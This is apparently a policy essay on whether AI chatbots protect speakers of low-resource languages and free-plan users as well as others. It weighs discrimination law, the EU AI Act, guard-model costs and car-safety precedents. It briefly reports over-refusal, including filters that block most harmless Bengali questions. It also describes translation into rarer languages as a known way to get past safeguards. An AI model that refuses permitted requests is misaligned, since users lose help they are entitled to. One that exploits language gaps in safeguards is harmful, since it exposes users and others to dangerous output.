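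Courts and departments have since gone further. *La. federal judge vacates EPA disparate impact regulations* (Dickerson, 2026) reports that in September a federal judge permanently barred the Environmental Protection Agency and the Justice Department from enforcing some disparate-impact requirements against Louisiana entities. *Justice, Education Departments Withdraw Seven Civil Rights Guidance Documents* (The EDU Ledger, 2026) reports that in November the two departments withdrew seven more civil rights documents, including some about pupils learning English.

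Hodan could still sue over intentional discrimination, but she would struggle to prove it. In her memo, Bondi accepts that language can be a proxy for national origin, but only if nothing else explains the difference in treatment. In a 1979 case about job preferences for veterans, the Supreme Court held that knowing a policy will hurt a group isn't the same as intending to hurt it. An agency that read the test results and, to save money, did nothing would therefore probably not be liable, unless there were evidence of intent, such as an email in which a manager wrote that Somalis didn't deserve a working chatbot.

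Bondi overstates the change by describing *Lau* as overruled. In *Sandoval* the court rejected only *Lau*'s reading of the statute. Congress passed a separate law in 1974 requiring schools to take appropriate action to overcome pupils' language barriers, so a school that replaced its language teachers with a poor chatbot could still be violating that law.

A 2024 health rule under the Affordable Care Act may help Hodan more. It requires a qualified human translator to check machine translations when accuracy is essential or the text is critical to a patient's access to care. The health department's July 2026 change was limited to Title VI, as LeadingAge notes, so it didn't remove this requirement. The agency could reply that its chatbot composes answers in Somali rather than translating them. That seems a poor reason to leave the answers unchecked, but the rule's wording allows the argument.

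The same memo encourages federal agencies to consider using AI and machine translation to communicate with people who have limited English. If agencies adopt these tools, more people in Hodan's position will depend on chatbots just as the government stops checking whether such tools disadvantage them.

### What California adds

State law gives Hodan a better claim against the agency. California bans discrimination in programmes that receive state money, and its regulations cover practices with discriminatory effects as well as intentional discrimination. The regulations define ethnic identity partly by shared language. She could ask a court to order the agency to fix the chatbot, but she couldn't get compensation under this law. The agency would have to justify the gap, and she could respond by pointing to a practical alternative, such as passing Somali-language questions about medicines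 to a nurse.

If a private company ran the chatbot, Hodan would turn to California's Unruh Civil Rights Act, which covers businesses and is unusual in naming *primary language* as a protected characteristic. The California Civil Rights Department's *Civil Rights at Business Establishments* (2025) explains that a business can't give someone inferior service or charge them more because of their primary language. Successful claimants can get at least $4,000 for each violation. However, the law has two limits.

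The California Legislature's *SB 600* (2015), which added primary language to the Act, created no new duty to provide services in languages other than English. The company could argue that if it may lawfully refuse to offer Somali at all, it may also offer an imperfect Somali service. This is the non-worseness claim again. Hodan could reply that by choosing to serve Somali speakers, the company took on a duty to serve them fairly.

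Proving intent is the larger obstacle. In the 1991 case about the landlord, the California Supreme Court also held that the Act generally requires intentional discrimination. A company that trained one model for everyone could win on that ground alone. Hodan's case would be stronger if the company had switched off an expensive filter only for messages in Somali, because it would then have deliberately treated people differently based on their language.

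The Act protects people within California's jurisdiction, so it covers a Hausa speaker in Los Angeles but almost certainly not one in Kano, even though OpenAI and several of its competitors are based in the state.

### The European Union's stricter rule

Suppose the agency and Hodan were in Sweden. The EU's Racial Equality Directive of 2000 bans direct and indirect discrimination by racial or ethnic origin in goods and services available to the public. It covers private companies as well as public bodies, so Hodan could use it against either kind of chatbot without having to prove intent.

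The closest precedent is about electricity meters in Bulgaria. A company had placed them at least six metres up in a mostly Roma district, supposedly to stop tampering, but at about head height elsewhere. In 2015 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that this could be ethnic discrimination, even though the complaint came from a shopkeeper who wasn't Roma. It told the Bulgarian court to consider whether the company could have prevented tampering in a less degrading way. Living in the district was a proxy for ethnicity, much as speaking Somali would be in Hodan's case.

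The Court has named language as one of the marks of an ethnic group. But in 2017 it found no ethnic discrimination when a Danish lender asked a Danish citizen born in Bosnia for extra identification, because a single factor such as country of birth doesn't establish someone's ethnic origin. It also required a disadvantage to a particular ethnic group, not just to people born abroad. Hodan would therefore have a stronger complaint if she argued that the chatbot is unsafe for Somalis, with the language as part of her evidence, than if she argued generally that it works best in Swedish.

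If she showed a disadvantage, the agency could defend itself by proving that its aim was *legitimate* and its means *appropriate and necessary*. Offering free health advice quickly is a legitimate aim. Necessity is harder to prove if a cheap repair exists. If Somali speakers ask 1,000 questions a month, a gap of three percentage points means 30 extra harmful answers a month, or 360 a year. An €18,000 repair that halved the gap for a year would prevent 180 harmful answers at €100 each, so the agency could hardly call the gap necessary. It would have a much better defence if the only repair cost €10 million and it warned users and offered them a nurse.

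The Court has held in sex discrimination cases that a government can't justify discrimination by budget savings alone. A private company could defend itself by citing the limits of its technology, but other companies' results might undermine that defence, since the best models now refuse harmful requests about as well in several rarer languages as in common ones.

### How large a gap counts?

The directive sets no percentage, and the result depends partly on how a court compares the groups. American employment regulators use a rough test called the *four-fifths rule*, which checks whether a group's hiring rate is below 80% of the best-treated group's rate. In Hodan's case, 96% of the answers Somali speakers get are safe, compared with 99% for English speakers. If a judge applied the rule to those rates, the ratio would be 97%, which passes easily. But Somali speakers get harmful answers four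 times as often, at 4% against 1%. The rule was designed for hiring, where applicants are often rejected, and it would miss nearly any gap in a service that usually works.

Claimants can exaggerate gaps too. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* warns that subtracting the worst group's result from the best group's overstates the gap, even if the system serves everyone equally well. Suppose a chatbot has a true harm rate of 2% in each of ten languages, and a tester asks 500 questions in each. Chance alone would typically leave the best and worst languages almost two percentage points apart. A claimant who picks the worst of ten languages should repeat the test in that language before going to court.

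Most claimants won't have any test results. The directive shifts the burden of proof to the defendant once a claimant has shown facts that suggest discrimination. But the Court decided in 2012 that a rejected job applicant had no automatic right to the employer's information. Although the Court added that a refusal to disclose anything could count against the employer, Hodan would still need someone to run the first test.

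### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act is more specific about technology, but it does less about language gaps than its reputation suggests. Since February 2025 it has banned AI systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, if they materially distort someone's behaviour in a way that causes, or is likely to cause, significant harm. The distortion doesn't have to be intended. The ban might cover a chatbot that steered people in debt towards ruinous loans, but giving Hodan a wrong dose doesn't exploit her situation, and neither does putting poorer users on a cheaper model.

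The Act's data rules address the problem more directly. Developers of *high-risk* systems must use data that represents the people the system is meant for, and must look for biases that could endanger health or lead to unlawful discrimination. Where appropriate, the instructions they provide must describe how well the system works for specific groups. For a system meant for Somali speakers, that could easily include results in Somali.

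Hodan's chatbot probably isn't high-risk, though, because it only gives information. It would be high-risk if the agency used it to decide who qualifies for benefits or to prioritise emergency patients. Olofsson (2025), in *When AI Can't Understand Your Language, Democracy Breaks Down*, complains that, with limited exceptions, the Act doesn't make developers report or guarantee performance in each language that affected people speak. She proposes making such reports mandatory. Her description of the Act is right for ordinary chatbots.

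Even the high-risk rules will not apply for some time. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026) explains that amendments passed in July moved the date for stand-alone systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and the date for AI built into products such as medical devices to 2 August 2028. Cooley lists 2 August 2030 for systems intended for public authorities. In the original Act, that date applied to systems already in use before the rules began, so a new agency chatbot may have to comply sooner.

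The amendments also make gaps easier to investigate. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) lets developers of ordinary AI systems, not only high-risk ones, use sensitive data such as ethnic origin where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. It gives the example of tools that assess permit applications and shut some groups out of public services. But it does not require most companies to look for bias.

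One new European Union ban does set a minimum in every language. Since 2 December 2026, companies may not market AI that foreseeably and repeatedly produces realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, unless it has reasonable and adequate safeguards. The law has no exemption for free plans or minority languages. The EU expects safeguards to withstand foreseeable attempts to get round them, so a company whose filter blocked such requests in Swedish but let them through in Somali would struggle to call it adequate.

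### Tests and moderators by language

The EU also has a voluntary code of practice that helps companies comply with the Act's rules for general-purpose models. Its safety chapter covers the most powerful models and concentrates on severe dangers, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. It largely leaves out everyday uses, such as medical advice in Somali. The chapter doesn't appear to contain a general duty to test in several languages. But companies' tests are supposed to match what realistic attackers could get out of a model, and since translation is a well-known attack, a thorough test should include other languages.

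The EU's Digital Services Act is one model for stronger reporting. It requires online platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU to publish, for each official EU language, the number of people they assign to content moderation and the accuracy of their automated moderation. If Facebook had faced such a rule worldwide, outsiders wouldn't have needed leaked documents to learn how unevenly it protected people.

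This duty mostly doesn't apply to chatbots. A chatbot that searches the web might count as a search engine under the Act, but only platforms have to provide the breakdown by language. The largest search engines do have to assess risks to fundamental rights and take linguistic differences into account. Somali isn't an official EU language, so a platform could publish figures for all 24 official languages without revealing anything about the moderation Hodan gets.

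### State chatbot laws

Some American states have passed safety rules that apply whatever the user pays. Since January 2026, California has required companies that offer *companion chatbots*, which can sustain a social relationship with a user, to have safeguards to prevent content that encourages suicide or self-harm. These safeguards must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. People injured by violations can sue for at least $1,000 for each one. A similar New York law took effect in November 2025.

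Neither law exempts free plans or limits the protection to English. A company whose software recognised suicidal messages only in English would be taking a serious legal risk, though courts may have to decide how well a safeguard must work in each language. These laws wouldn't have helped Hodan's baby, because they don't cover wrong doses. California also excludes chatbots used only for customer service, which may include the agency's chatbot.

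### The agency and the company

| Law | Public agency's chatbot | Private chatbot with the same fault |
|---|---|---|
| Title VI (US) | Covered if federally funded, but Hodan must prove intent | Rarely covered |
| California's rules for state-funded programmes | Covered, and effects count | Not covered without state funding |
| Unruh Act (California) | Probably not covered | Covered, but Hodan must generally prove intent |
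| Racial Equality Directive (EU) | Covered, and effects count | Covered, and effects count |
| AI Act's high-risk rules (EU) | Only for certain uses, such as deciding on benefits | Only for certain uses, such as emergency triage |
| Companion chatbot law (California) | Probably not covered | Covered if it can sustain a social relationship |

In California the agency faces stricter discrimination rules than the company, which seems right because Hodan would have to move to use another county's health service, whereas she can switch to another company's chatbot. In Europe the same directive covers both the agency and the company, so any difference is more likely to be in which justifications a court accepts.

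The agency could stop the harmful answers by making the chatbot refuse to answer in Somali, but Hodan could challenge that as discrimination too, because Somali speakers would lose a chatbot that everyone else kept. Referring Somali speakers to a nurse who speaks their language would be much easier to defend.

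## Would one safety floor for everyone work, and what would it cost?

A safety floor would probably work for protections that are cheap to run and easy to test, such as crisis helplines and filters against self-harm instructions. It would work less well for medical advice, because nobody yet knows how to guarantee good advice in a language the model handles poorly. Checking whether chatbots meet the floor may be harder than paying for it. Anthropic has cut the computing power one guard system needs to about 1% of what the model itself uses, but most low-resource languages still lack the tests needed for checking.

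### Four kinds of floor

A government or an industry body could write the rule in several ways.

| Rule | Who could check it | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| The same guard models on every plan | An auditor with access to the company's systems | Guard models that fail in some languages, and wrong advice that no filter recognises |
| A minimum test score in each supported language | Outside testers with good prompts and native-speaking reviewers | Harms the test leaves out, and languages the company doesn't list |
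| No extra charge for named protections | A consumer regulator | Protection that comes from having a better model |
| Published results by plan and language | Researchers who repeat some of the tests | Bad results that nobody acts on |

The minimum score has some official support. *Building Safer AI for All Languages* (Song, Cho and colleagues, 2026) calls for "measurable thresholds for language support" but doesn't specify how high they should be. Song and Cho work at South Korea's AI Safety Institute, and their co-authors at the United Nations Development Programme.

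Mustafa and Wu (2026), in *Evaluating Multilingual Safety Benchmarks for Low-Resource Languages in the Majority World*, want test designers to report safety results for every language by default. Olofsson's proposal for the EU would put a similar duty on developers. Neither proposal covers reporting by subscription plan, which would be needed to reveal a gap between free and paying users.

The ban on charging extra for safeguards comes from car safety. In 2018 the UN General Assembly called on countries to ensure that new vehicles have seatbelts, airbags and active safety systems "fitted as standard", according to Autocar Pro's *Democratising safety*. A similar rule for chatbots might cover crisis referrals, self-harm filters and warnings about dangerous drug combinations.

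No prominent advocate seems to have proposed requiring the same guard models on every plan, perhaps because a company could comply without protecting everyone. The same guard model can protect people who use one language but not those who use another. Mustafa and Wu cite a test of 13 guard systems in Singapore, where people use several languages on the same platforms. WildGuard scored 78.89 out of 100 at spotting harmful content in Singlish, the local form of English, and 2.32 in Tamil. Amazon's Bedrock Guardrails scored 66.50 in Singlish and 0.06 in Chinese, even though plenty of Chinese text exists.

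A minimum score avoids that problem, but whether a model meets it depends on the test. Researchers got unsafe answers from ChatGPT 53% of the time with FLAMES, a Chinese test built around local values, but only 1.6% and 3.1% of the time with two simpler Chinese tests. If the rule allowed 5%, a company that could choose its own test would pass with either of the simpler ones.

The score also depends on how the tester runs the model. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published in July, gives Luna 55.7 on HealthBench Professional. OpenAI's August figures, which used the lowest reasoning setting, give it 44.1. Other differences between the two tests may explain part of the change, but a floor of 50 would mean little unless it specified the settings. The sensible choice is the settings most free users get.

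### Do the tests exist?

Mustafa and Wu reviewed 37 sets of test questions, or *benchmarks*, published between 2019 and 2026, of which 27 measure safety and 10 measure general ability. Nine of the 10 ability benchmarks focus on low-resource languages, but only 7 of the 27 safety benchmarks do. So researchers have often worked out how to collect good questions in a language but have not tested safety in it. Central Asia, the indigenous languages of the Americas and much of sub-Saharan Africa are largely missing from safety testing.

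Most of the safety benchmarks also use formal, standard language, and 18 of the 27 don't account for dialects or for people who mix languages. On one Indonesian benchmark, models that seemed safe in formal Indonesian gave far more unsafe answers in everyday Indonesian, Javanese and other local languages. A company could therefore meet a safety floor tested in formal Indonesian while its model still gave unsafe answers to many Indonesians.

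Scores are also hard to compare between languages, so equal scores don't guarantee equal protection. In a contest to detect hate speech, the best system scored 0.85 in Bodo, a language of north-east India, and 0.81 in English. But the Bodo examples were easier, and the people who labelled them agreed with each other more often.

Mustafa also rated each benchmark on nine qualities, and Wu independently rated 12 of the same benchmarks. Their ratings matched exactly only 51% of the time, so small differences between ratings mean little. The counts of languages and benchmarks are more reliable.

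Public bodies and industry groups have started to build shared tests. MLCommons, an industry consortium, released its AILuminate safety test in English in December 2024 and added French in February 2025. In 2025 Singapore's AI safety institute led a joint test by government institutes of two open models in ten languages, including Swahili, Farsi and Telugu. These tests show that several countries can agree on a method, though neither project had covered Hausa by then.

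Developers usually publish more about each model than about each language. The July system card gives results for Sol, Terra and Luna side by side, which helps anyone comparing plans, but few of the reports that Yong and colleagues examined described safety testing in several languages.

It also describes a method that might suit a floor better than testing with deliberately hard prompts. OpenAI took real ChatGPT conversations, had a new model rewrite the last reply, and counted how often the new replies broke OpenAI's rules. It forecast that about 0.02% of Sol's replies, or 200 in every million, would break the rules on mental health. But OpenAI made this forecast only for Sol, the paid model, and used only conversations from people who let it train on their data. Outsiders can't repeat the test, so a regulator would need access to the data or an auditor inside the company.

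### What guard models cost

The best public figures come from Anthropic. Its first "constitutional classifiers" checked users' messages and Claude's answers, mainly for help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. They cut the success rate of attacks from 86% to 4.4%. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the classifiers also raised computing costs by 23.7% and made Claude refuse an extra 0.38% of harmless requests. A more accurate version, which read each message together with its answer, raised computing costs by 50%.

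The current system uses far less computing power because it doesn't give every conversation a full check. A simple program checks the activations Claude has already computed for signs of danger, which takes almost no extra computing power. It passes about 5.5% of exchanges to a larger guard model, according to the United Nations University's summary, *From Catching Bad Words to Understanding Bad Intent*. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), a paper by Anthropic's researchers, reports that the system needs one-fortieth of the computing power used by the version that read everything in full. The system refused 0.05% of real traffic.

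We can turn these percentages into a rough price for a million conversations. The estimate assumes that each conversation has five messages, that a large model costs 1 cent per conversation to run and a small one 0.1 cents, and that a guard costs the same in dollars for either model. It also assumes that both of Anthropic's percentages apply to the large model.

| | First version | Current version |
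|---|---|---|
| Added cost per million conversations | $2,370 | $100 |
| As a share of the large model's cost | 23.7% | 1% |
| As a share of the small model's cost | 237% | 10% |
| Harmless messages refused | 19,000 | 2,500 |

The model prices are invented, so the dollar amounts could easily be several times too high or too low. The guard's cost as a share of the model's cost is more informative. A guard that adds 1% to the cost of an expensive model can add 10% to the cost of a cheap one, and the first version would have cost more than twice as much as the small model. A company could fairly have called that version unaffordable for free users, but it would be much harder to say so about the current one.

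A guard against wrong medical advice would cost more than a guard against weapons, because health questions are much more common. If the larger guard model had to check 30% of exchanges instead of 5.5%, and nearly all the added cost came from that step, the added cost would rise from $100 to about $545 per million conversations, more than half the cost of running the small model. The guard would also have to detect wrong medical advice, which is much harder than recognising a recipe for nerve gas.

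A floor could therefore include weapons and self-harm filters for every user at little cost, and require full medical checks only for the most dangerous questions.

### Cars without airbags

In 2014 Global NCAP, a group that crash-tests cars, tested five small cars that together made up about a fifth of the new cars sold in India the year before. It chose the entry-level version of each, and none had airbags as standard. All five got zero stars out of five for protecting adults, according to Global NCAP's *Crash Tests Show India’s Cars Are Unsafe*. The group's chairman, Max Mosley, said Indians should be able to expect "the same basic levels of safety as standard" as customers elsewhere, according to CarAdvice's *Global NCAP slams Indian small car safety following mass failure*.

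Latin America had the same problem. The 2017 Chevrolet Spark came with ten airbags in the United States and none in Mexico, according to WGBH's *Crash Test Dummies Show the Difference Between Cars in Mexico and U.S* (2016). Latin NCAP, the region's crash-testing programme, estimated that an airbag typically cost less than $50 to make. Consumers International found that when customers asked about safety, some dealers quoted the European crash ratings instead of the Latin American ones. A company that quotes its chatbot's English safety scores to a customer in Nigeria would be doing much the same.

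Governments then set minimum standards. Argentina and Brazil passed laws requiring airbags by 2014. India introduced front and side crash tests for new models in October 2017 and for all models two years later. India also required a driver's airbag and later a front passenger's airbag, according to a 2021 government answer in the Rajya Sabha, the upper house of its parliament.

Renault raised the price of the Kwid, one of India's cheapest cars, by 10,000 to 15,000 rupees when it added a package of safety equipment, according to Autocar Pro's *Maruti Suzuki Alto K10 upgraded to meet AIS-145 safety norms*. Entry-level cars cost roughly 300,000 to 500,000 rupees around that time, so the increase was only roughly 2% to 5%. David Ward, then head of Global NCAP, said in Business Insider India's *Killer Indian roads are going to be safer now* that manufacturers elsewhere had tried to absorb the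 cost once safety equipment became compulsory.

Many cars have become much safer since. Ward said in Bloomberg's *The Global Struggle to Build Safer Cars* (2025) that almost all the Indian cars failed when the tests began, and that India's best-selling car now has five stars. The Chevrolet Onix, a best-seller in Latin America, went from zero to five stars in under a decade, according to *The US Invented Life-Saving Car Safety Ratings. Now They're Useless*.

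The number of lives this saved is harder to determine. A British study by TRL forecast that minimum standards could prevent up to 40,000 deaths in Argentina, Brazil, Chile and Mexico between 2016 and 2030, according to Latin NCAP's *More than 440000 deaths and serious injuries could be prevented*. TRL's 2018 update, *Vehicle safety standards*, estimated that the crash rules already under way would save 11,000 car occupants by 2030. Both figures are predictions, so they don't prove that the laws worked.

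The choice of protection also matters. The Inter-American Development Bank estimated that wider use of electronic stability control, together with the anti-lock brakes it builds on, could cut deaths in the region by 19%, while more frontal airbags would cut them by only 3.5%. Stability control can cost as little as $50 per car, according to Global NCAP's *Costs and Benefits of ESC in Selected G20 Countries*. A campaign that focused on airbags because they are better known could miss the protection that would save more lives. Regulators could make the same mistake with chatbots if they required filters for bomb recipes but ignored wrong advice about medicine doses.

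Alex Tabarrok, an American economist, argues that car safety standards can backfire. His figures, quoted in Isegoria's *Unsafe Cars Can Save Lives*, assume that airbags cost about $250, which adds 5% to the price of a $5,000 car. Some buyers might then keep riding motorcycles, which have no airbags and are far more dangerous than a zero-star car. If enough of them did, requiring airbags would increase deaths.

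Ward replies that there is no real evidence of this, because Indian families often keep the motorcycle for the city and use the car for longer trips. That is plausible, but Ward has campaigned for these rules for years, and nobody seems to have measured the effect properly. Autocar Pro's *Maruti Suzuki Alto K10 Now Offers 6 Airbags as Standard* reports that small-car sales in India have been falling for a long time and that buyers of these cars are sensitive to price. Safety rules are only one of several possible reasons for the decline.

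Tabarrok's argument is a good one against requiring the most expensive model for everyone, but it is weaker against requiring chatbot safeguards that add little to the cost.

### An alert that needed a paid option

A company can also leave some customers with less protection by accident. The Boeing 737 MAX has two sensors that measure the angle between the wings and the oncoming air. An alert was supposed to tell pilots when the sensors disagreed by more than 10 degrees for more than 10 seconds. Boeing meant the alert to be standard on every plane, but it worked only if the airline had also bought an optional dial showing the angle. Fewer than 20% of the planes delivered before the first crash had the dial.

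The House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report* on the plane describes this as a software mistake, though people sometimes describe it as Boeing selling safety as an extra. In July 2015 a supplier tied the alert to the dial while fixing a different fault. Boeing tested and accepted the change without noticing the link.

Boeing behaved worse after it discovered the problem in August 2017. It postponed the repair until 2020, kept delivering planes, and wrote a notice to airlines that it never sent. A year after the discovery, it gave the Indonesian airline Lion Air a manual that described a working alert. Boeing didn't tell the American aviation regulator until November 2018, according to Insurance Journal (2019), after a Lion Air plane had crashed and killed 189 people. Aviation Today's *Boeing Knew the AOA Disagree Alert on the 737 MAX Didn’t Work* (2019) reports that both that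 plane and the Ethiopian Airlines plane that crashed the following year lacked the alert.

A working alert might not have prevented either crash. Neither Boeing nor the regulator considered the alert critical to safety, and the more serious fault was in software that pushed the plane's nose down after a bad sensor reading. But the committee concluded that the alert could have revealed Lion Air's faulty sensor before the fatal flight.

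Boeing's *737 MAX Software Updates* states that the company "doesn’t put a price on required safety features". A ban on charging for named protections wouldn't have caught the problem with the plane's alert, which was nominally free but didn't work without an optional dial. Somebody had to test a plane without the dial. Similarly, a chatbot's allergy warning might depend on a long memory that only subscribers get, even if nobody decided to charge for the warning. Testers should therefore start with the cheapest version, as Global NCAP did in India.

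### Would companies drop small languages?

A company that can't meet a safety floor in some language might stop offering that language. OpenAI's rollout of ChatGPT Health is a reason to take this seriously. In January 2026, OpenAI opened the feature to a small group of early users on free and paid plans, but not in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom (*Introducing ChatGPT Health*). Euronews (2026) noted that health and data rules are stricter there. In July, OpenAI extended the feature to all American adults, according to Thurrott's *Health in ChatGPT is Rolling Out to All US Users*, but still hadn't said when Europeans would get it. The Decoder considers EU privacy rules and a possible "high-risk" label under the AI Act likely reasons.

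Europeans could still ask ordinary ChatGPT about their health, but they could not connect their medical records or use the separate space OpenAI had built with extra privacy for health conversations. If the rules did keep the feature out, they may have deprived Europeans of a protection as well as a convenience.

Europe is also a rich market. OpenAI has strong reasons to return there eventually, and much weaker financial reasons to keep serving Hausa speakers.

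Whether the risk is worth taking depends on how likely the company is to withdraw. In the earlier invented case, a group suffers 30 serious harms a month with a weak chatbot, 20 after a cheap repair and 50 with no chatbot. If a floor would force the company either to make the repair or to leave, the group would suffer fewer harms on average as long as the chance of leaving is below one in three. The chance would probably stay below that for a floor requiring a cheap filter, but it might not for one requiring medical advice in Hausa to be as good as in English.

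If the safety floor covers only "supported" languages, a company can avoid the rule by taking a language off its list while the model keeps answering in it. Hausa is already in much the same position in ChatGPT. It would be better to apply the floor to any language in which the chatbot regularly answers many people.

Song and colleagues suggest working in stages, because nobody can test a model's safety in a language it barely understands. The model first has to read the script and follow simple instructions. Until it can, a company could keep the service open, warn users in their own language that the answers are unreliable, and refer users with dangerous questions to a helpline or another human source. Such a warning is a weak safety floor, but it is better than giving users a confident wrong answer.

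### Over-refusal, small developers and low ambitions

A company could meet a limit on harmful answers by refusing almost everything. Mustafa and Wu describe a filter that blocks text that is statistically unusual for the model, on the theory that attacks will be unusual too. It blocked 87.1% of harmless questions in Bengali, which has about 230 million native speakers, and 97.9% of harmless questions that mixed languages.

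Better systems make the same mistake to a lesser degree. In one benchmark, Claude gave fewer harmful answers in Arabic and Thai than in English but was also more likely to treat harmless requests as dangerous. A second limit, on how many harmless requests the chatbot may refuse, seems necessary. But only 5 of the 27 safety benchmarks measure over-refusal systematically, so for many languages someone would have to build the test first.

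Small developers have a fair complaint about the cost of testing. Detecting a one-point gap takes roughly 1,550 prompts per language. One project paid language professionals between $19 and $54 an hour. At those rates, if a native speaker needs five minutes to read and rate each answer, a single round of testing would cost about $2,500 to $7,000 per language. OpenAI could easily afford that, but a start-up offering 50 languages would have to spend between $120,000 and $350,000, and might have to pay again whenever it changed models.

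Sharing test questions publicly would reduce the burden, because each set needs writing only once, though good ones take a lot of work. A collection of hateful and abusive posts in 15 African languages, for example, needed more than 20 institutions and outside funding. A regulator could also exempt small companies, as the EU does in some of its rules for online platforms, but then patients who use a small company's health app would have no floor. Putting most of the duty on the developer of the underlying model seems fairer, because safeguards trained into the model carry over to every app built on it. The small company would still have to test whatever it added or removed.

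Companies may also treat a safety floor as a target. A company that has to keep harmful answers below 1% may stop trying to improve once it reaches 0.9%, and lawmakers may take years to tighten the limit. Car regulators avoid some of this by combining a legal minimum with star ratings that reward manufacturers for doing better. India's government proposed requiring six airbags but dropped the plan after the country launched its own crash ratings, which require six airbags for a car to be eligible for four or five stars. Several manufacturers then made six airbags standard across their models, even though the law didn't require them.

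Ward admitted to Bloomberg that when Euro NCAP, the European crash-rating programme, studied the effect of its ratings on buyers about 25 years ago, it found surprisingly little. He said the ratings mainly work inside the company, where an engineer can argue for spending more because the car would otherwise get only three stars. Published chatbot scores could work the same way even if hardly any users read them. Ward also warns against setting the top rating so high that manufacturers in poorer markets don't bother trying, and prefers to raise the standard every few years. But he thinks getting safety features into every car ultimately takes regulation.

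### Safeguards that follow capability

Safeguards against catastrophic misuse, such as getting help with biological weapons or major cyberattacks, need a different rule. They mainly protect people other than the user, so their strength should depend on how much damage the model could help someone do, and very little on what the user pays.

In OpenAI's GPT-5.6 family, for example, Sol is the most capable model, Luna is the cheapest, and Terra is in between. OpenAI treats all three as "High" risk, the second-highest level on its scale, for both cybersecurity and biological and chemical weapons. If it had given Luna weak safeguards because Luna is cheap, attackers would have used Luna.

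The three models' safeguards differ, though. OpenAI trained all three to be safe, but only Sol and Terra also have classifiers that monitor the model's activations and can interrupt an answer. OpenAI says it adapted the safeguards to each model's abilities. That is the right principle, because a less capable model may need fewer layers of safeguards to reach the same level of risk.

It is hard to check whether OpenAI applied the principle correctly. Luna did somewhat worse than Sol in OpenAI's simulated break-ins, but there were so few attempts that the difference could easily be chance. Luna may be clearly weaker in other ways that justify leaving out the classifiers, but an outsider can't easily tell whether a company left out a safeguard because the model doesn't need it or because the model is cheap. A floor could require the company to publish the evidence for that decision.

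Matching safeguards to a model's capability can also mean stricter limits for paying customers. OpenAI reports that Sol's cyber safeguards block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those on earlier models, and that they interfere with some harmless work. Users can retry blocked requests on a less capable model. Subscribers might be annoyed to pay more and be refused more often, but they have no good claim to equal treatment here, because the extra risk falls on other people.

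Price still matters indirectly because anyone can open a free account, often without leaving a payment record. A company may therefore need to monitor free accounts more closely for signs of an attack, but that never justifies giving them weaker filters.

For ordinary advice, a company with a limited budget can reasonably start with languages that have millions of users, but a weapons filter has to work in every language the model understands, however few people speak it.
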